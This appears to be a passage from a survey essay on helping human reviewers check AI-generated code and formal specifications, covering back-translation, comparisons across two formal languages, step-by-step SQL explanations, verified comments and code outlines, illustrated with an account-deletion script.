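Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text. Their score averages the share of faithful texts a system accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. A single model that saw both the request and the formal text scored between 79.6 and 84.0 in the four formal languages, and claimcheck between 87.9 and 93.1. Part of claimcheck's lead came from better instructions. When the single model also received a list of harmless rewordings and common errors, the lead shrank to between 4.2 and 6.0 points.

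When the translating model could see the request, the system caught fewer of the unfaithful texts, by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. This is the best available evidence that a summariser given the intention tends to repeat it.

Most of claimcheck's lead came from fewer false alarms, though. In three of the four languages, it caught fewer real mismatches than the well-instructed single model, with the largest gap in Lean (88.4% against 95.9%). Its advantage also depended on which model made the comparison. When that model also saw the formal text, the strongest model tested did about as well in a single step. Back-translation may therefore add little with the best current models.

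The deletion script shows why the method might help. An agent given the request can summarise the script as "Warns inactive customers, then deletes their accounts" without examining the code closely. A model given only the script has to work from the code, and might write, "For every account whose last login was more than 365 days ago, or that has no login date, sends a warning and immediately deletes the account." The comparing model could then flag the accounts without a login date, which the request doesn't mention.

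The model might also translate the script incorrectly, by relying on the label "inactivity_warning" instead of the code or by leaving out the default date. Even a perfect translation might not expose the missing month, because "sends a warning and immediately deletes the account" is compatible with the request to "warn, then delete". The script matches the request on this point, but the request doesn't match what the company wants.

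A person who read the back-translation might notice the word "immediately", so it would make sense to show reviewers the translation as well as the verdict. This would give them one more sentence to read. Nobody has tested this with human reviewers. Amster and colleagues' formal texts were also single contracts (statements of what a program guarantees) and theorems, all short enough to take in at once. A script whose effect depends on the order of its steps may be harder to translate.

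### Finding a question in a disagreement

Back-translation can also lead to a question that a person can answer without reading formal text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a system that writes several formal versions of a rule, translates each one back into English and compares the translation with the original clause by clause. If two plausible versions remain, Monty looks for a concrete case where they differ. One rule required an item inserted into a list to appear at the chosen position. Two versions differed only when the inserted item was empty, so Monty would generate a question about that case.

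With a fairly small model, this raised Monty's accuracy from 75% to 91.6% on one set of rules. A program that already knew the right answers simulated the user. Real people would make mistakes, as students did when they judged small databases for Zhong and colleagues.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, look for disagreement between two versions of a requirement, each written in a different formal language. Their system builds both languages for each task from fragments of a model's earlier attempts. Both languages can express the requirement, but their building blocks differ, so the model cannot copy the structure of one answer into the other. The system accepts the result only if a logic solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

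Using different languages is meant to stop a model from confirming its own mistake by repeating it. When two versions in different languages were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way somewhat less often than two versions in a single language (21.9% of the time against 25.2% on one benchmark, and 5.7% against 10.1% on another). The drawback is that the system usually gives no answer, accepting a version for only about 30% of the tasks on the first benchmark and 9% on the second. By the stricter of the two main measures, between 44% and 69% of the accepted versions were correct, depending on the model and benchmark.

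Human readers never see either language, so the method doesn't make a plan more legible by itself. It helps a reviewer by showing where the two languages produce different results. One task was to decide whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word. The description didn't cover an empty word. In one language, eight of the model's ten versions did not count an empty word as a match, while in the other all ten did. The results from either language alone would have made the question seem settled.

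Two versions of the deletion rule might likewise disagree about missing login dates, and the agent could then ask the head of accounts what to do. As with TiCoder's tests, though, the agent would not ask about a mistake that both versions shared.

### Cheaper ways to attach prose to code

Simpler measures put prose beside or inside the code and leave the reviewer to compare the two. The table gives invented examples of how four of these measures might present the script's rule about missing login dates.

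| Measure | What the reviewer might see | What keeps it true to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | "Take the last login, or 1 January 1970 if there is none." | The rules produce it from the script every time. |
| A label beside the line | "Gets the last login, with a default for missing dates" | Nothing, but the reader can compare it with the line. |
| A named step | `accounts_with_no_login_date()` | The step runs, but its name may not fit what it does. |
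| Pseudocode written first | "if the account is inactive: warn and delete" | Nothing, because a model still has to write the script. |

Fixed rules have the best results with people who don't program. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) deals with database queries in SQL.

The STEPS system splits a query into clauses and replaces each keyword with a fixed phrase, such as "Return" for SELECT. It then lists the clauses in the order the database carries them out. If a step is wrong, the user edits the English and the system rewrites that part of the query.

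Twenty-four people, ten of whom had never used SQL, had ten minutes for eight tasks with each of three systems. On average they completed 5.7 tasks correctly with STEPS, 3.5 with a system that offered drop-down menus and 1.7 with one that asked yes-or-no questions. People without SQL experience did about as well as the others. The systems also differed in how users could correct a query, so the explanations may not account for the whole gain. About one in seven of the queries completed with STEPS was still wrong. The rules covered only queries that read data, though Tian and colleagues expect that adding rules for queries that change data would be straightforward.

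An exact rendering is about as long as the code and still leaves the reader to think through the cases. *SQLucid* (2024), which presents a later system based on STEPS, reports that three people observed using the original struggled with descriptions alone, especially when a query combined several tables. The new system therefore ties its explanations to the data. Virk and Liu likewise cite research in which spreadsheet users diagnosed generated code better when a tool split its work into separate columns. For the deletion script, this would mean showing a few of the 37 accounts from a dry run beside the sentence about missing dates. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) studied 24 spreadsheet users with varying programming experience, but it asked about their trust, confidence and understanding of the system rather than the faults they caught.

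Labels beside the code are quicker to read. In *Ivie*, Yan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had a model write a short explanation next to each block or expression. After using these labels, 32 programmers answered 90.2% of questions about an unfamiliar function call correctly, compared with 65.0% after using a chatbot. The questions were about what the call did, not whether it was the right call. In a sample of sessions, 83% of the correct answers used the exact wording of a label, so a false label would probably have led to wrong answers.

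Labels seem to help less when the task is to find a fault. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, exact comments didn't make programmers better at judging assertions, and programmers took about 115 seconds per assertion with them, compared with 94 without. Ten more developers then thought aloud as they worked. In 31 of 50 judgments, they read the prose first and used the code to confirm what they had understood, which could make it hard to disregard a misleading label. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it. A label for the deletion script might therefore help more if it gave an example, such as "An account opened this morning would be deleted", than if it paraphrased the line.

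A machine can check some labels before the reviewer sees them. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a C program together with assertions about it. A checker then tests each assertion on every possible run of a reduced version of the program, in which loops repeat at most five times. The assertions that pass become English comments marked "FACT". With these comments, crowdworkers with a background in information technology answered eight of ten questions about the programs more accurately. On one question, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%. But the researchers had built each question around one of the verified facts, so the comments contained the answers.

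A verified fact can also falsely reassure readers. A checker could prove that whenever the deletion script deletes an account, `last_login` is earlier than `CUTOFF`. A model might translate this into English as "FACT: every deleted account was last used more than a year ago." The assertion is true of the variable only because the script has just replaced the missing dates with 1970, and the English is false for the 37 paying customers. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that partial facts may lead people to believe that the whole program is correct.

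A prose outline gives the reviewer less to read. Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Outlines for Code*, had models divide a function into sections and describe each in a short sentence. In one example, the outline was about half as long as the code. Professional developers rated 60% of the outlines excellent, and in the case studies 83.8% were completely correct. The ratings don't show whether outlines help reviewers find faults. A model can keep the outline current by updating it whenever the code changes, but each update can introduce new errors.

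An agent could instead build the outline into the script as a few named steps:

```
old_login = accounts_with_login_before(CUTOFF)
no_login = accounts_with_no_login_date()
warn_and_delete_immediately(old_login + no_login)
```

Because these lines are the code that runs, they can't leave out a step that the script carries out at this level, as a separate list of phases could. Someone who has never used Python could probably spot both questionable decisions. But the names are still prose, and a function doesn't have to do what its name suggests. The shorter version with `accounts.inactive` hid the rule about login dates behind a single word. A company could reduce the risk by having a programmer check such functions once and letting agents build plans only from the checked ones. The head of accounts would then judge three lines, and the programmer wouldn't need to read every new plan in full.

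Experiments on names offer only indirect support. Neumüller and colleagues found that naming algorithms helped, most clearly among developers with medium experience. But those were standard algorithms with agreed names, and a company's rule for closing accounts has no such name. The exercises also measured comprehension rather than whether developers caught faults in a plan.

Pseudocode can look almost the same as these named steps, or as the English that fixed rules produce, but its value to a reviewer depends on whether it comes before or after the script. Shi and colleagues suggest that a user could approve an outline before the model writes the code, since an outline is easier to review than code. But the model could add `or VERY_OLD` after the approval, as it could with any prose plan. If fixed rules produce the pseudocode from the finished script, the default date has to appear in it,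 and the reviewer at least has a chance to ask about it.
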